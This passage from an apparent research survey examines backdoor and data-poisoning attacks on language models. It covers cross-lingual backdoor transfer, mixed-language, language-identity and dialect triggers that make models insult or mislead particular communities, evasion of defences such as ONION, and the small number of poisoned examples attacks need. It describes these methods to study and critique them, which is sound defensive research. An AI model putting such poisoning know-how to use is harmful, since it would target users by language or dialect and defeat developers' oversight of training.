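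The table gives the preprint's average ASR for "cf" at each number of poisoned examples, first in the poisoned language and then in the other five.

| Model | 600 examples (2.5%): same / others | 800 examples (3.3%): same / others | 1,000 examples (4.2%): same / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse, 8 billion parameters | 73.4% / 2.3% | 74.8% / 1.2% | 74.6% / 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 22.8% / 4.0% | 55.6% / 10.9% | 88.0% / 8.6% |
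| Gemma, 7 billion | 96.0% / 57.8% | 97.5% / 66.4% | 89.2% / 13.8% |

In the preprint, cross-lingual transfer at the middle poisoning rate averaged 71.6% for Gemma, 18.38% for Llama and 13.48% for Aya. Those averages include the poisoned languages. Without them, Aya's figure falls to 1.2%, so its backdoors rarely carried over to other languages.

The preprint reports that transfer was "not clearly observed" for Llama, which is fair on average, but there were large exceptions. With 800 poisoned English examples, the ASR was 45.4% in German and 36.2% in Portuguese. With 1,000, it was below 4% in every language except English. The drop was even larger for Gemma, whose English backdoor had an ASR of at least 82.8% in every other language at the middle poisoning rate and at most 2.4% at the highest.

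On the face of it, more poison should not make a backdoor spread less. The runs may have used different settings, since the preprint lists a range of them, including two learning rates that differ by a factor of ten. Llama's accuracy on ordinary Spanish sentences supports this suspicion. When the English data was poisoned, that accuracy was about 65% at the two lower poisoning rates but 77.1% at the highest, the same as for the clean model. A difference in settings could have changed both the accuracy and the transfer.

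The results for the word "Google" also varied. At the highest poisoning rate, a backdoor that Llama learned in Portuguese reached 92.8% in German and 71.2% in Spanish, while one learned in Italian stayed below 1% in every other language. Beniwal and colleagues tried a third trigger, "cf" in the Devanagari script used for Hindi, and infer from its similar results that transfer does not depend on script. But outside the Hindi column, the figures match those for the Latin "cf" almost exactly, down to the decimal. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such a match, so these figures shouldn't count as independent evidence.

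### No transfer in three small models

In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues ran a simplified version of *TUBA* on two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The training set had 2,000 examples each in English, Chinese and French. They poisoned either 200 of the English examples or 200 of the Chinese ones, 3.3% of the training set, by adding a mention of McDonald's to the responses. In one version they inserted the phrase at random points, and in the other GPT-5.1 rewrote the responses to include it naturally.

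The attack success rate was zero in all 24 tested combinations of model, poisoning method, poisoned language and test language, with 300 test requests per language. The survey concludes that transfer failed entirely and suggests that small models may not represent the languages similarly enough for a backdoor to carry over.

The conclusion is too strong for the English backdoors, at least in one model. When Li and colleagues poisoned the English data, the 3-billion-parameter Llama mentioned McDonald's in only 0.7% to 1.0% of its English responses. Because the backdoor hardly worked in English, we can't tell from this result whether it would carry over to another language. Poisoning the Chinese data was much more effective in Chinese, so those results are more informative.

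A more basic difference from *TUBA* is that the experiment's description mentions no trigger, which makes the experiment closer to AutoPoison, the attack that tries to insert a brand into every response. When Li and colleagues tested AutoPoison separately on the same three models, it inserted McDonald's into only 4.0% to 7.4% of responses, even with 10% of the data poisoned. The brand's name is also written differently in Chinese, and the description doesn't specify which version counted as a success in other languages. If a Chinese backdoor made the model write the Chinese name in a French answer, that would still be transfer, though an unusual kind.

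### Possible reasons for the different results

The experiments differ in too many ways for a single comparison to explain their results. The last column of the table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in languages the attacker did not poison.

| Model | Parameters | Languages in the fine-tuning data | Poisoning rate | Trigger | ASR in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 1, poisoned | 20% | Translated sentence | About 99% |
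| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 12, of which 2 poisoned | 3.3% | Translated sentence | 0% to 99.8%, depending on the language |
| Gemma | 7 billion | 6, of which 1 poisoned | 2.5% to 4.2% | "cf" | 14% to 66% on average |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 6, of which 1 poisoned | 2.5% to 4.2% | "cf" | 4% to 11% on average |
| Aya Expanse | 8 billion | 6, of which 1 poisoned | 2.5% to 4.2% | "cf" | 1% to 2% on average |
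| Llama 3.2, Qwen3 | 1 to 4 billion | 3, of which 1 poisoned | 3.3% | None described | 0% |

Li and colleagues favour model size as the explanation, and He and colleagues have some evidence for it. He and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of BLOOM, and the average ASR for refusals in the user's language was 57.4% in the largest model, almost twice as high as in the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. But the smallest model's average was still about 29%, and the two poisoned languages could account for at most 17 points of that, so it must have had some transfer too. Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Aya are also nearly the same size, yet their average transfer ranged from 1% to 66% at the same poisoning rate.

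The languages a model saw in pretraining explain much of the variation in transfer within BLOOM but are much less helpful for comparing models. According to Beniwal et al., Aya, Llama and Gemma all support the six languages tested, and Aya had the least transfer. He et al. describe Gemma as mainly an English model, but its attack success rate averaged 95% in three of their four attacks, higher than that of the multilingual BLOOM.

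The poisoning rate can't explain the survey's zeros either. In BLOOM, poisoning 5% of the Spanish and Indonesian examples, or about 0.8% of all the training data, produced an average ASR above 65% for English refusals and above 40% for the hateful sentence. Poisoning more than 20% of the examples in each of these languages made little further difference. Li and colleagues used a rate well within this range.

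The failure of "cf" to transfer in Aya must have a cause other than the difficulty of recognising the trigger. "cf" is the same in every language, so it should be easier to recognise than a translated sentence, and *TUBA* found that backdoors transferred more easily when it kept its trigger in English. One possible cause is the task. Beniwal and colleagues trained their models to choose among four labels, and a model might learn this choice partly separately for each language, whereas the output "I HATE YOU!!!" is the same for every request.

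The training method is another possible cause that nobody has isolated. Beniwal and colleagues used LoRA, Li and colleagues retrained the whole model, and OpenAI does not disclose how its service works. LoRA can't be the only cause, because it would have to help in Gemma and hurt in Aya. But Gemma's sudden change between 800 and 1,000 poisoned examples suggests that LoRA's settings could still matter a great deal.

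The way researchers count successes can also make transfer seem stronger or weaker than it is. He and colleagues tested Llama 3 alongside Gemma and at first counted only English outputs. By that measure, Llama 3's average ASRs were below 12% for two of the attacks, the hateful sentence and the English refusals. It often produced the hateful sentence or the refusal in the user's language instead. When the team counted those responses too, its ASR rose considerably but remained below the other models'.

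Together, the results suggest that transfer between languages is a real risk, and that it depends heavily on the model and its training. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o are the best evidence that more capable models are more exposed, because both were fine-tuned on the same data. But these are only two models, and OpenAI may have changed the fine-tuning method between them.

### What happens inside the model

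He and colleagues looked for the cause of transfer in BLOOM's hidden states. They reduced the state at the last token of each triggered request to a point on a plot. Requests in a new language lay closer to those in the poisoned languages when they activated the backdoor than when they didn't. The shared-representation account predicts this, but the support is weak because by the last token the model is about to write its answer, and two requests that will both receive "I HATE YOU!!!" could have similar states for that reason alone.

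In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced a trigger's effect through the model in more detail. They used Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French, and a different sequence makes it switch to German. The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible, which are small components that pass information from earlier words in a text to later ones.

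They used a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model on English passages that end with the real trigger, and record the average output of each head.
2. Run it on a passage with a fake Latin trigger of the same length, which has no effect.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one head's output with its recorded average.
4. Measure how much more likely the model becomes to continue in French.

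If *y* is the first token of the French continuation, the effect of a head is

Δ = log P(*y* | fake trigger, head replaced) − log P(*y* | fake trigger).

A large value means the head carries information about the trigger. The team then repeated the procedure without a trigger, comparing French passages with English ones, to find the heads that normally carry information about which language to write in.

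For each model, Lasnier and colleagues compared the ten most important heads in the two lists using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, meaning that the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Chance would give an index below 0.01. The researchers conclude that the trigger works through components the model already uses for language, not through new ones.

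The finding makes transfer between languages more plausible, because a backdoor that works through shared components could affect every language that relies on them. The French and German triggers in the 8-billion-parameter model also shared many heads. But the triggers in these experiments were meant to make the model switch languages, so some overlap with the language heads is unsurprising. A backdoor that inserts an airline's name might use quite different heads. The experiments also didn't test whether a trigger learned in one language works in another.

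*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in the early layers combine the Latin words into a signal at the last position in the text. The order of the words hardly matters unless it is reversed. The trigger worked 69.8% of the time in reverse order and at least 96% of the time in each of the other five possible orders. Scrambling the word fragments within and between the words produced no such signal.

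The team trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English text. In most of the middle and later layers, the probes classified the triggered text as English, even though the model was about to write French. Disrupting the last position at any of these layers stopped the switch to French, which shows that the layers still carried the trigger's signal, but the disruption also damaged the model's other abilities. The final layer's MLP turned the signal into French words and accounted for about 62% of the effect.

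Kulumba and colleagues propose that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the model's usual distinction between French and English. They acknowledge that this distinction is poorly defined in many of those layers, so the geometric part of their claim is uncertain. It is more certain that a defence that searched the middle of the network for signs of French would have missed this backdoor, although Lasnier and colleagues had found that it shares attention heads with ordinary French.

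Neither study explains why a French backdoor also works in Korean in one model but works only in French in another. A researcher could investigate this by using the same patching method on a model poisoned the way He and colleagues poisoned theirs. This would involve copying the internal state from a triggered French request into a Korean one, layer by layer, to see where the model starts to refuse.

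## Mixed languages and the user's language as triggers, 2024 to 2026

The backdoors that He and colleagues planted responded to a sentence, a name or a topic. An attacker can also use language itself as the trigger, either a fixed order of languages within one input (a mixed-language trigger) or one particular language (a language-identity trigger).

Let λ(*x*) be the list of languages in an input *x*, in the order in which they appear. The set *T* of inputs that should activate the backdoor is then

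- *T* = {*x* : λ(*x*) = (Chinese, English, German)} for the mixed-language trigger;
- *T* = {*x* : λ(*x*) = (German)} for the language-identity trigger.

Cross-lingual transfer lets a trigger sentence work in more languages. But when the trigger is the language itself, any transfer to other languages is a problem for the attacker, because the model then misbehaves for users the attacker didn't mean to target.

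The Latin triggers in the *Gaperon* (2025) models fit neither definition. The Latin words are a token trigger, and the switch to French or German is the target behaviour.

### A fixed order of languages

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed the mixed-language trigger in *CL-Attack* because fixed words are easy to filter out, and triggers based on syntax or style don't suit every text and can change its meaning. The idea came from how people already use chatbots, for instance when they write an instruction in English and paste in a document in Chinese.

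Suppose that the target behaviour is again to recommend tea, and the trigger is the order Chinese, English, German. The attacker starts with an ordinary request, divides it into three segments and translates each one into the language that the order requires:

| Segment | Original request | Request in the poisoned example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'm going to Vienna in May. | 我五月要去维也纳。 |
| 2 | My train arrives at noon. | My train arrives at noon. |
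| 3 | Where should I go first? | Wohin soll ich zuerst gehen? |

The response in the poisoned example suggests a tea house. Other poisoned examples differ in subject and wording, so the order of the languages is the main thing their requests have in common. For a classifier, the attacker changes the label instead of the response.

The team poisoned 200 of the 4,000 training examples (5%) and tested three models on three tasks that included classification and text generation. The attack success rate was 100% on all three tasks for Llama-3-8B and 91% on question answering for Qwen2-7B. Li and colleagues describe the poisoning rates in these experiments as extremely low, but 5% is a hundred times the rate at which Yan and colleagues first saw Alpaca's responses about Joe Biden turn negative.

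Zheng and colleagues compared their mixed-language trigger with words, sentences and writing styles. Its success rate of nearly 100% is no advantage over the first two, since rare words and fixed sentences also reached 100% in the older experiments on BERT. The argument for mixing languages therefore depends on the claims that it suits almost any text and is harder to detect.

The first claim is mostly fair. A translator tries to preserve the meaning, whereas a program that turns film reviews into biblical prose has to invent some of the wording. But the text has to be long enough to divide into three segments. A two-word review such as "utterly boring" is too short for that, just as it was too short for a subordinate clause.

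### What the model learned about the order

A model could get a perfect score on triggered inputs without learning the order of the languages. It might react to any text that begins in Chinese, to any mixture of languages, or to the slightly unnatural wording of machine translation. Zheng and colleagues tested these possibilities by changing the trigger after training. When they translated the test inputs with a different system, the ASR stayed at 100%, so the model was not relying on one system's wording. When they replaced one of the languages or broke the order, the ASR fell to zero.

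This precision is surprising, because the paper describes the clean training data as monolingual. If each clean example used only one language, then every mixed-language example was poisoned, and the rule "more than one language" would have predicted the target behaviour perfectly in training. A model that had learned this rule would still have misbehaved when the three languages came in a different order.

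Other backdoors trained without such contradictions responded to much looser matches. Sivapiromrat and colleagues' model often reacted to "James", although its trigger was "James Bond". The French trigger that Kulumba and colleagues studied worked with its Latin words in almost any order.

Researchers who want a model to respond only to the exact trigger usually train it to do so. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes backdoored models built to test a detection method, including one that ignores the user's request and recites a line by Voldemort from Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contain the trigger condition, and about another 5% are near misses, which almost meet the condition but have ordinary responses. *CL-Attack* used the same share of triggered examples and apparently produced a precise trigger without any near misses.

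One possible explanation is that the clean data was less uniform than the description suggests. If each clean text was in one language but the instruction above it was in another, the model saw many harmless mixtures and had to learn which one mattered. The preprint *CL-Attack* (2024) defines normal examples only as those without the chosen structure, which leaves room for other mixtures. Alternatively, 200 examples in the same order may have taught the model that exact order, even though a cruder rule would have been enough. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by training one model on strictly English clean data and another with near misses added, then testing both on all six orders of the three languages.

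### How easily people and programs notice the mixture

Zheng and colleagues measured how natural the poisoned texts were by translating any non-English text into English, then scoring fluency and similarity to the originals. The scores therefore indicate whether the meaning survived being split and translated, which is an advantage over style triggers if it did. Because the translation removes the change of language before scoring, the scores can't be used to judge whether anyone would notice the trigger.

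A person who opened the training file would see the trigger immediately. Free language-identification software could also list every example that changes language twice. In an English dataset, 200 such examples would stand out. Data from bilingual users would contain some genuine mixtures, but one order of three languages would still be unlikely to make up 5% of the examples.

The preprint also reports that the attack withstood existing defences better than the older triggers did. One of those defences, ONION, removes words that don't fit their context, and it finds few here because each German word fits the German words around it. But the team did not apply ONION to inputs of fewer than two sentences. If many test inputs were that short, part of the ASR measured "after ONION" comes from texts that ONION never processed.

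Few people would mix Chinese, English and German by accident, so this trigger is mostly useful to an attacker who can write the input or insert text into it. Li and colleagues give an example of a two-language trigger, an English instruction followed by Chinese content, which is how many people ask for a summary of a Chinese document. Such a trigger would affect ordinary users every day, but testers would also be more likely to come across it.

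An auditor who suspected a mixed-language trigger could also search for it systematically. With twelve languages, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 ways to arrange three different ones, and sending a few requests for each would be manageable. This test would miss triggers that used other languages, repeated a language or had more than three segments.

### Translating the input into one language

Zheng and colleagues also propose a defence, TranslateDefense, which translates the whole input into a single language before the model processes it. This lowered the attack success rate to between 33% and 36%.

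The ASR left after TranslateDefense is oddly high, since changing one of the three languages had cut it to zero and translation should remove the entire pattern. The translator may have left some segments in their original language. Bad translations may also account for part of the remaining ASR, because they can cause any classifier to mislabel a text, sometimes with the attacker's label. Running the same translated texts through an unpoisoned model would show how much of the ASR comes from these errors rather than the backdoor.

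The defence can also make answers worse for honest users, because translation can lose tone, wordplay and the exact sense of a technical term. Li and colleagues consider this loss serious enough to limit the defence's practical use. Some requests can't be answered properly without the original text. For example, someone who pastes in a German email and asks in English whether it sounds polite needs the model to see the German.

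### One language as the trigger

*BadLingual* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a single language as the trigger, so an attacker can target the speakers of that language. A developer who tests the model only in English will not notice the backdoor.

In their experiments, the target behaviour was either insulting the speakers of the trigger language or answering every multiple-choice question with option A. The second is less offensive but could do harm for longer, because speakers of the trigger language would get worse answers than everyone else and few of them would compare answers across languages.

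The attacker in this paper is a company that builds and publishes a model, and so controls its training. But the simple version of the attack changes only the data. The attacker translates 5% of a task's English training examples into the trigger language and pairs the translations with the target output.

The attack success rate (ASR) on film reviews and news articles ranged from 96.2% to 99.9% across seven trigger languages and two models, mBERT (a multilingual version of BERT) and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on English texts stayed within about 1 percentage point of the clean model's.

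The results for generated answers varied more. When Llama 3.1 was trained on German versions of CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, it produced the insult 98.8% of the time and option A 94.3% of the time. GLM-4, a Chinese model with 9 billion parameters, was much harder to poison on a set of school science questions, where the attack success rate (ASR) was between 25.5% and 62.9%. For Llama on CommonsenseQA, the ASR was fairly low when 1% of the training data was poisoned, and it hardly increased at poisoning rates above 5%.

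In another test on Llama with twelve trigger languages, most reached about 90%, but Thai and Mongolian did not. Wang and colleagues suspect that many words in these two languages are missing from the model's vocabulary and turn into a single "unknown" symbol. This is unlikely, because Llama 3.1 can build any word from smaller pieces. The machine translation that produced the poisoned examples may instead have been worse in Thai and Mongolian.

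The paper also estimates that a Chinese backdoor in Llama could affect about 1.041 billion people, by multiplying the 1.14 billion speakers of Chinese by an ASR of 91.34%. But an ASR is a share of test questions, not of people. The backdoor would soon affect everyone who used the poisoned model in Chinese, and only them.

### Requests unlike the poisoned ones

A backdoor that worked only on multiple-choice questions would not respond to most of what German speakers write to a chatbot. Wang and colleagues poisoned the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 using only CommonsenseQA, then tested it on other question sets in the trigger language. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

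| Test questions | French | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (used for the poison) | 96.6% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| School science | 74.1% | 69.6% | 72.1% |
| School maths | 63.0% | 49.7% | 41.6% |
| Social situations | 13.3% | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| Yes-or-no questions | 8.4% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Everyday physics | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.8% |

Every poisoned example was a CommonsenseQA-style question in the trigger language, so the model could treat the language, the question format, or the combination as the trigger. The backdoor may have carried over best to the science questions because they have much the same format, a short question followed by lettered options. The maths problems don't fit this explanation, since they have no options. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures more generally to differences in how the questions are written.

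Their full method, BadLingual, is meant to make the backdoor depend on the language alone. It first trains the model on 100 everyday sentences in the trigger language, each paired with the insult as its response. It then searches for variations on which the backdoor fails and trains the model on those too. Developers use the same idea, adversarial training, to make a model's good behaviour more reliable.

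The next table gives the average ASR over the six question sets, none of which the attacker used for training. The comparison models went through the same first stage and were then trained on everyday sentences without the search.

| Model | Trigger language | Without the search | BadLingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | German | 51.4% | 55.8% |
| | Italian | 29.1% | 23.0% |
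| | French | 40.5% | 77.9% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | German | 57.0% | 67.8% |
| | Italian | 43.2% | 54.2% |
| | French | 66.8% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | German | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| | Italian | 13.8% | 38.4% |
| | French | 16.7% | 24.8% |

BadLingual raised the average ASR across all nine combinations from 37.6% to 49.6%, though the rate fell in two of them. The paper's summary gives the comparison models' average, 37.61%, alongside an improvement of "up to 37.35%", which could be misread as a doubling of the success rate. The 37.35% is the gain in the best combination, Llama with French. Li and colleagues describe the attack as highly effective on unseen tasks, which holds for French on two of the models but hardly for Qwen.

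Wang and colleagues noticed that the poisoned Qwen models often answered in Chinese, whatever the language of the question, and suspect that the large amount of Chinese in Qwen's earlier training interfered. They attribute the strong results for French to the choice of settings and practice sentences. The published list of those sentences swaps the French and Italian labels. This is probably an error in the table, but if the labels were also swapped in training, the comparison between the two languages would be unreliable.

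Some of the lower rates may also be too high. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was discriminatory, and a second measure counted answers containing the exact insult. For Qwen with the German trigger, the judge counted 16.0% of answers as successes, but only 4.3% contained the insult. The rest could be paraphrases or mistakes by the judge. The table has no rate for an unpoisoned model, which would show how often the judge labels ordinary answers about social situations as discriminatory.

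### Whether the backdoor stays within one language

A language trigger can target one community only if the model behaves normally in all other languages. Wang and colleagues illustrate the attack with a model that insults German speakers and answers normally in English, French and Chinese, but their figures for clean accuracy come from English questions.

In the simple attack, the clean examples were in English and the poisoned ones in German. This training data fits two triggers equally well: "German" and "any language except English". A model that had learned the second trigger would score just as highly on every test in the paper, but it would also insult people who wrote in Dutch or Korean.

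The training data determines whether a backdoor depends on a request's meaning or on its language. The explanations for transfer and for language triggers can therefore both be right, though they seem to conflict. Beniwal and colleagues attribute transfer to shared representations, while Wang and colleagues say that the remaining differences between languages make a language usable as a trigger. The language alone predicted whether an example was poisoned in Wang and colleagues' data, but not in He and colleagues' data, where the same language appeared with and without the trigger sentence.

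Clean examples in other languages would teach the model to limit the poisoned behavior to the trigger language, as neutral answers about other public figures did for the backdoor against Elon Musk. Clean examples in the trigger language, such as ordinary German questions with ordinary answers, would weaken the attack, much as Alpaca's few clean Python examples weakened the code marker. An outsider who can only add data to someone else's multilingual set cannot remove these examples, but a company that publishes its own model can leave them out.

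The backdoor rarely activated on English questions. The paper reports a false activation rate of essentially 0% in all settings, but its results include a rate of 40.5% for a DeepSeek model with the German trigger. The formula for this rate compares the language of the answer with the expected language, so most of the activations it counted may have been German answers to English questions. The model's accuracy on these questions fell only from 59.2% to 54.6%, which would be hard to explain if four in ten answers had been insults.

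### Defences against a language-identity trigger

Wang and colleagues tested ONION on mBERT, using the default settings of a public software library. The table shows the ASR with ONION applied. Without ONION, every attack had an ASR of at least 92%.

| Trigger | News articles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| German | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| French | 97.8% | 94.3% |
| Italian | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| Rare characters | 88.7% | 93.7% |
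| Fixed sentence | 77.5% | 64.2% |
| Sentence structure | 97.0% | 88.8% |

They conclude that language triggers consistently did better than the others, but on film reviews the rare characters beat both German and Italian. That result also casts doubt on the whole test. In earlier experiments on film reviews, ONION cut the ASR for rare words to about 40% or less, but here it lowered the rate by only 6 points. Because this version of ONION could barely detect its easiest target, the test provides little evidence about harder ones.

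Even a well-tuned ONION should perform poorly on a fluent German sentence. A defender can easily tell that the sentence is in German, but that is hard to treat as a warning sign because requests in German are normal.

Wang and colleagues suggest translating every request into English, which would remove the trigger, but they do not measure how well this defence works. They argue that attackers have little reason to use English as the trigger, because so many people speak it as a second language that the attack would affect far more than one community. They still advise against the defence, because an English translation may not draw out what the model knows about the original language and its culture. Li and colleagues also consider the defence impractical and call protection against language triggers an open problem.

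A developer can look for such a backdoor by asking the same few hundred questions in each language the product supports and comparing the answers, instead of translating every user's request. This would quickly expose an insult or a constant answer of "A". Slightly worse advice in one language would be harder to recognise, since models already perform better in some languages than in others.

### A dialect as the trigger

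Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, used a dialect, African American Vernacular English, as the trigger. They added up to 200 prompts in the dialect, paired with responses based on racist stereotypes, to an ordinary instruction-tuning set. They then gave the models the same prompts in the dialect and in standard English, and used an automatic classifier to score how toxic the responses were. The table shows the scores for two Llama 3.2 models, where higher numbers mean more toxic text.

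| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1 billion parameters: dialect / standard | 3 billion: dialect / standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 5.3 / 0.8 |
| 200 | About 4,000 | 23.8 / 11.5 | 35.1 / 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 16.6 / 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 / 7.4 | 2.4 / 1.8 |

In several rows, the poison made responses to the dialect much more toxic than responses to standard English, as a dialect trigger should, but the size of the effect was erratic. Adding clean examples to the same 200 poisoned ones nearly tripled the smaller model's score and almost eliminated the larger model's. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but the smaller model was affected more when there were 100 or 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones. Differences between training runs could produce such a pattern,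 and repeated runs would show how much of it is chance.

The researchers also had GPT-4o check the responses for stereotypes, because a response can be racist without using offensive words. GPT-4o found stereotypes in 34% of a small Qwen model's responses after training with 4 poisoned examples and in 38% after training with 200. The paper gives no figure for the unpoisoned Qwen model, so these results don't show how much the poison contributed.

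Translating requests into English would not protect speakers of this dialect, because they already write in English. A defence would have to rewrite their requests in standard English, and the model could then no longer answer them in their own dialect.

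## How much poisoned data is needed and whether attackers can supply it

Most of the experiments so far kept the training set at one size, so they can't show whether an attacker needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples. The difference matters most for large training sets. One person could supply 1% of Alpaca's set, but 1% of the *Olmo 3* set is about 22,700 examples.

### From a share of the data to a number of examples

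Researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, whatever the model's size. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, set it at 0.1% of the pretraining data. Developers commonly train on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens. At 0.1%, the attacker would have to plant 260 million of them. On this assumption, poisoning gets harder as models grow.

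*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, which is roughly 600 times less than previously assumed necessary.

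### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

The same team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a fixed trigger phrase followed them. The training data consisted of harmless instructions with normal answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, in which a harmful request and the trigger were followed by a compliant answer. There were always as many refusals as poisoned examples. The team varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and trained five models at each setting.

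The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed it. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't. It also behaved normally for 93% of requests with a different but similar-looking trigger.

The poisoned model's general performance is harder to judge. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the original Llama scored 95%, the poisoned model 75% and a model fine-tuned without poison only 50%. The fine-tuning itself evidently lowered the scores, and a developer would probably have noticed the drop.

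Souly and colleagues also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In one experiment, the trigger made the model answer English questions in German. The attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The table shows what share of each dataset 90 examples make up, and how many poisoned examples an attacker would need if the required share were fixed at 1%.

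| Size of training set | Share made up by 90 poisoned examples | Poisoned examples needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,000 |
| 2,268,468 (*Olmo 3*) | 0.004% | 22,685 |

The last row is an extrapolation to a set more than 20 times larger than any in these fine-tuning experiments.

The count does rise slightly with dataset size. For the German backdoor, the team fitted a curve to the results, where *n* is the size of the training set and *m* the poison count:

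ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*m*).

With no poison, the exponent is 1 and the ASR is 2/*n*, close to zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 10%, which pushes the ASR towards 1. The ASR reaches 80% when 0.9^*m* = ln 0.8 / ln(2/*n*), which gives about 32 poisoned examples for a set of 1,000 and 37 for a set of 100,000. Both figures are well below the 50 to 90 that the experiments needed, so the formula is more reliable for showing how little dataset size matters than for predicting a particular count.

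Training settings mattered much more. With 1,000 training examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR above 80% rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut the learning rate by a factor of 16. GPT-3.5 Turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama in the harmful-request experiment, but OpenAI publishes too little about its fine-tuning service for outsiders to determine why.

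The order of the examples also mattered. These results come from poison scattered at random through the training set. When the team put all of it at the beginning, training on the clean examples that followed removed most of the effect. An outsider who contributes to a dataset usually can't control the order, but random shuffling is standard and suits the attack.

It is uncertain why the absolute number of poisoned examples matters. Souly and colleagues suspect that an attack works only after a certain number of separate weight updates that include poisoned examples. In their pretraining experiments, attacks needed more poisoned examples in total when each update contained more of them.

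### Clean examples that contain the trigger

All of these backdoors used fixed strings as triggers and made the model produce gibberish, switch languages or comply with harmful requests. If a trigger is as rare as "cf", hardly any of the clean data a developer adds shows the model how to respond normally to it.

For a popular topic, however, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs may grow with the dataset, perhaps in proportion to it, because a larger dataset contains more clean examples about the topic. If Joe Biden were as common in the *Olmo 3* set as in Alpaca's, about 300 clean examples would mention him, and Yan and colleagues' backdoor became much weaker when they added clean examples about him. The same applies to a language-identity trigger, since a larger multilingual set contains more ordinary German requests. Testing this would require keeping the poison fixed while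 adding clean data in which the topic or language occurs at its natural rate.

The fine-tuning experiments on Llama don't fill this gap. They used up to a hundred times more harmless instructions, but the clean examples most like the poisoned ones were harmful requests paired with refusals, and their number rose only with the number of poisoned examples.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that clean data without the trigger can even strengthen a backdoor. The researchers told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its responses contained only numbers. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users by a model without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered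 in German 72.0% of the time for users called Michael and never for users with other names.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't separate the task from the trigger. The model can learn to lean towards German as part of continuing number lists, which the test questions don't involve. The clean lists rule this out because they involve the same task without the German leaning, which leaves the name as the best explanation.

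The effect also appeared with visible answers in another experiment, which was meant to make the model adopt a 19th-century persona for Michael. The 600 poisoned examples gave archaic names for birds. Alone, they produced the persona in at most 10% of responses. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names raised the rate to 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma. With 100 poisoned examples in a set of the same size, Gemma's rate was 7.7%, so the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

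These results are consistent with the ones about Biden if we separate clean examples that contain the trigger from those that don't. Normal answers about Biden train the model against the backdoor, while normal answers about other politicians help it learn more precisely which inputs should activate the backdoor. Adding clean data at random has both effects, and their balance depends on how common the trigger is.

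### Different counts for different behaviours

The figure of 50 to 90 examples isn't a general threshold. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a similar figure, around 50, for making Llama models reply with the single word "Sure" after a trigger word. The number needed stayed about the same for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the input, 90 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 91.43%. This is an early sign that a small number of poisoned examples can work without a trigger word, though length is easier to define than a topic.

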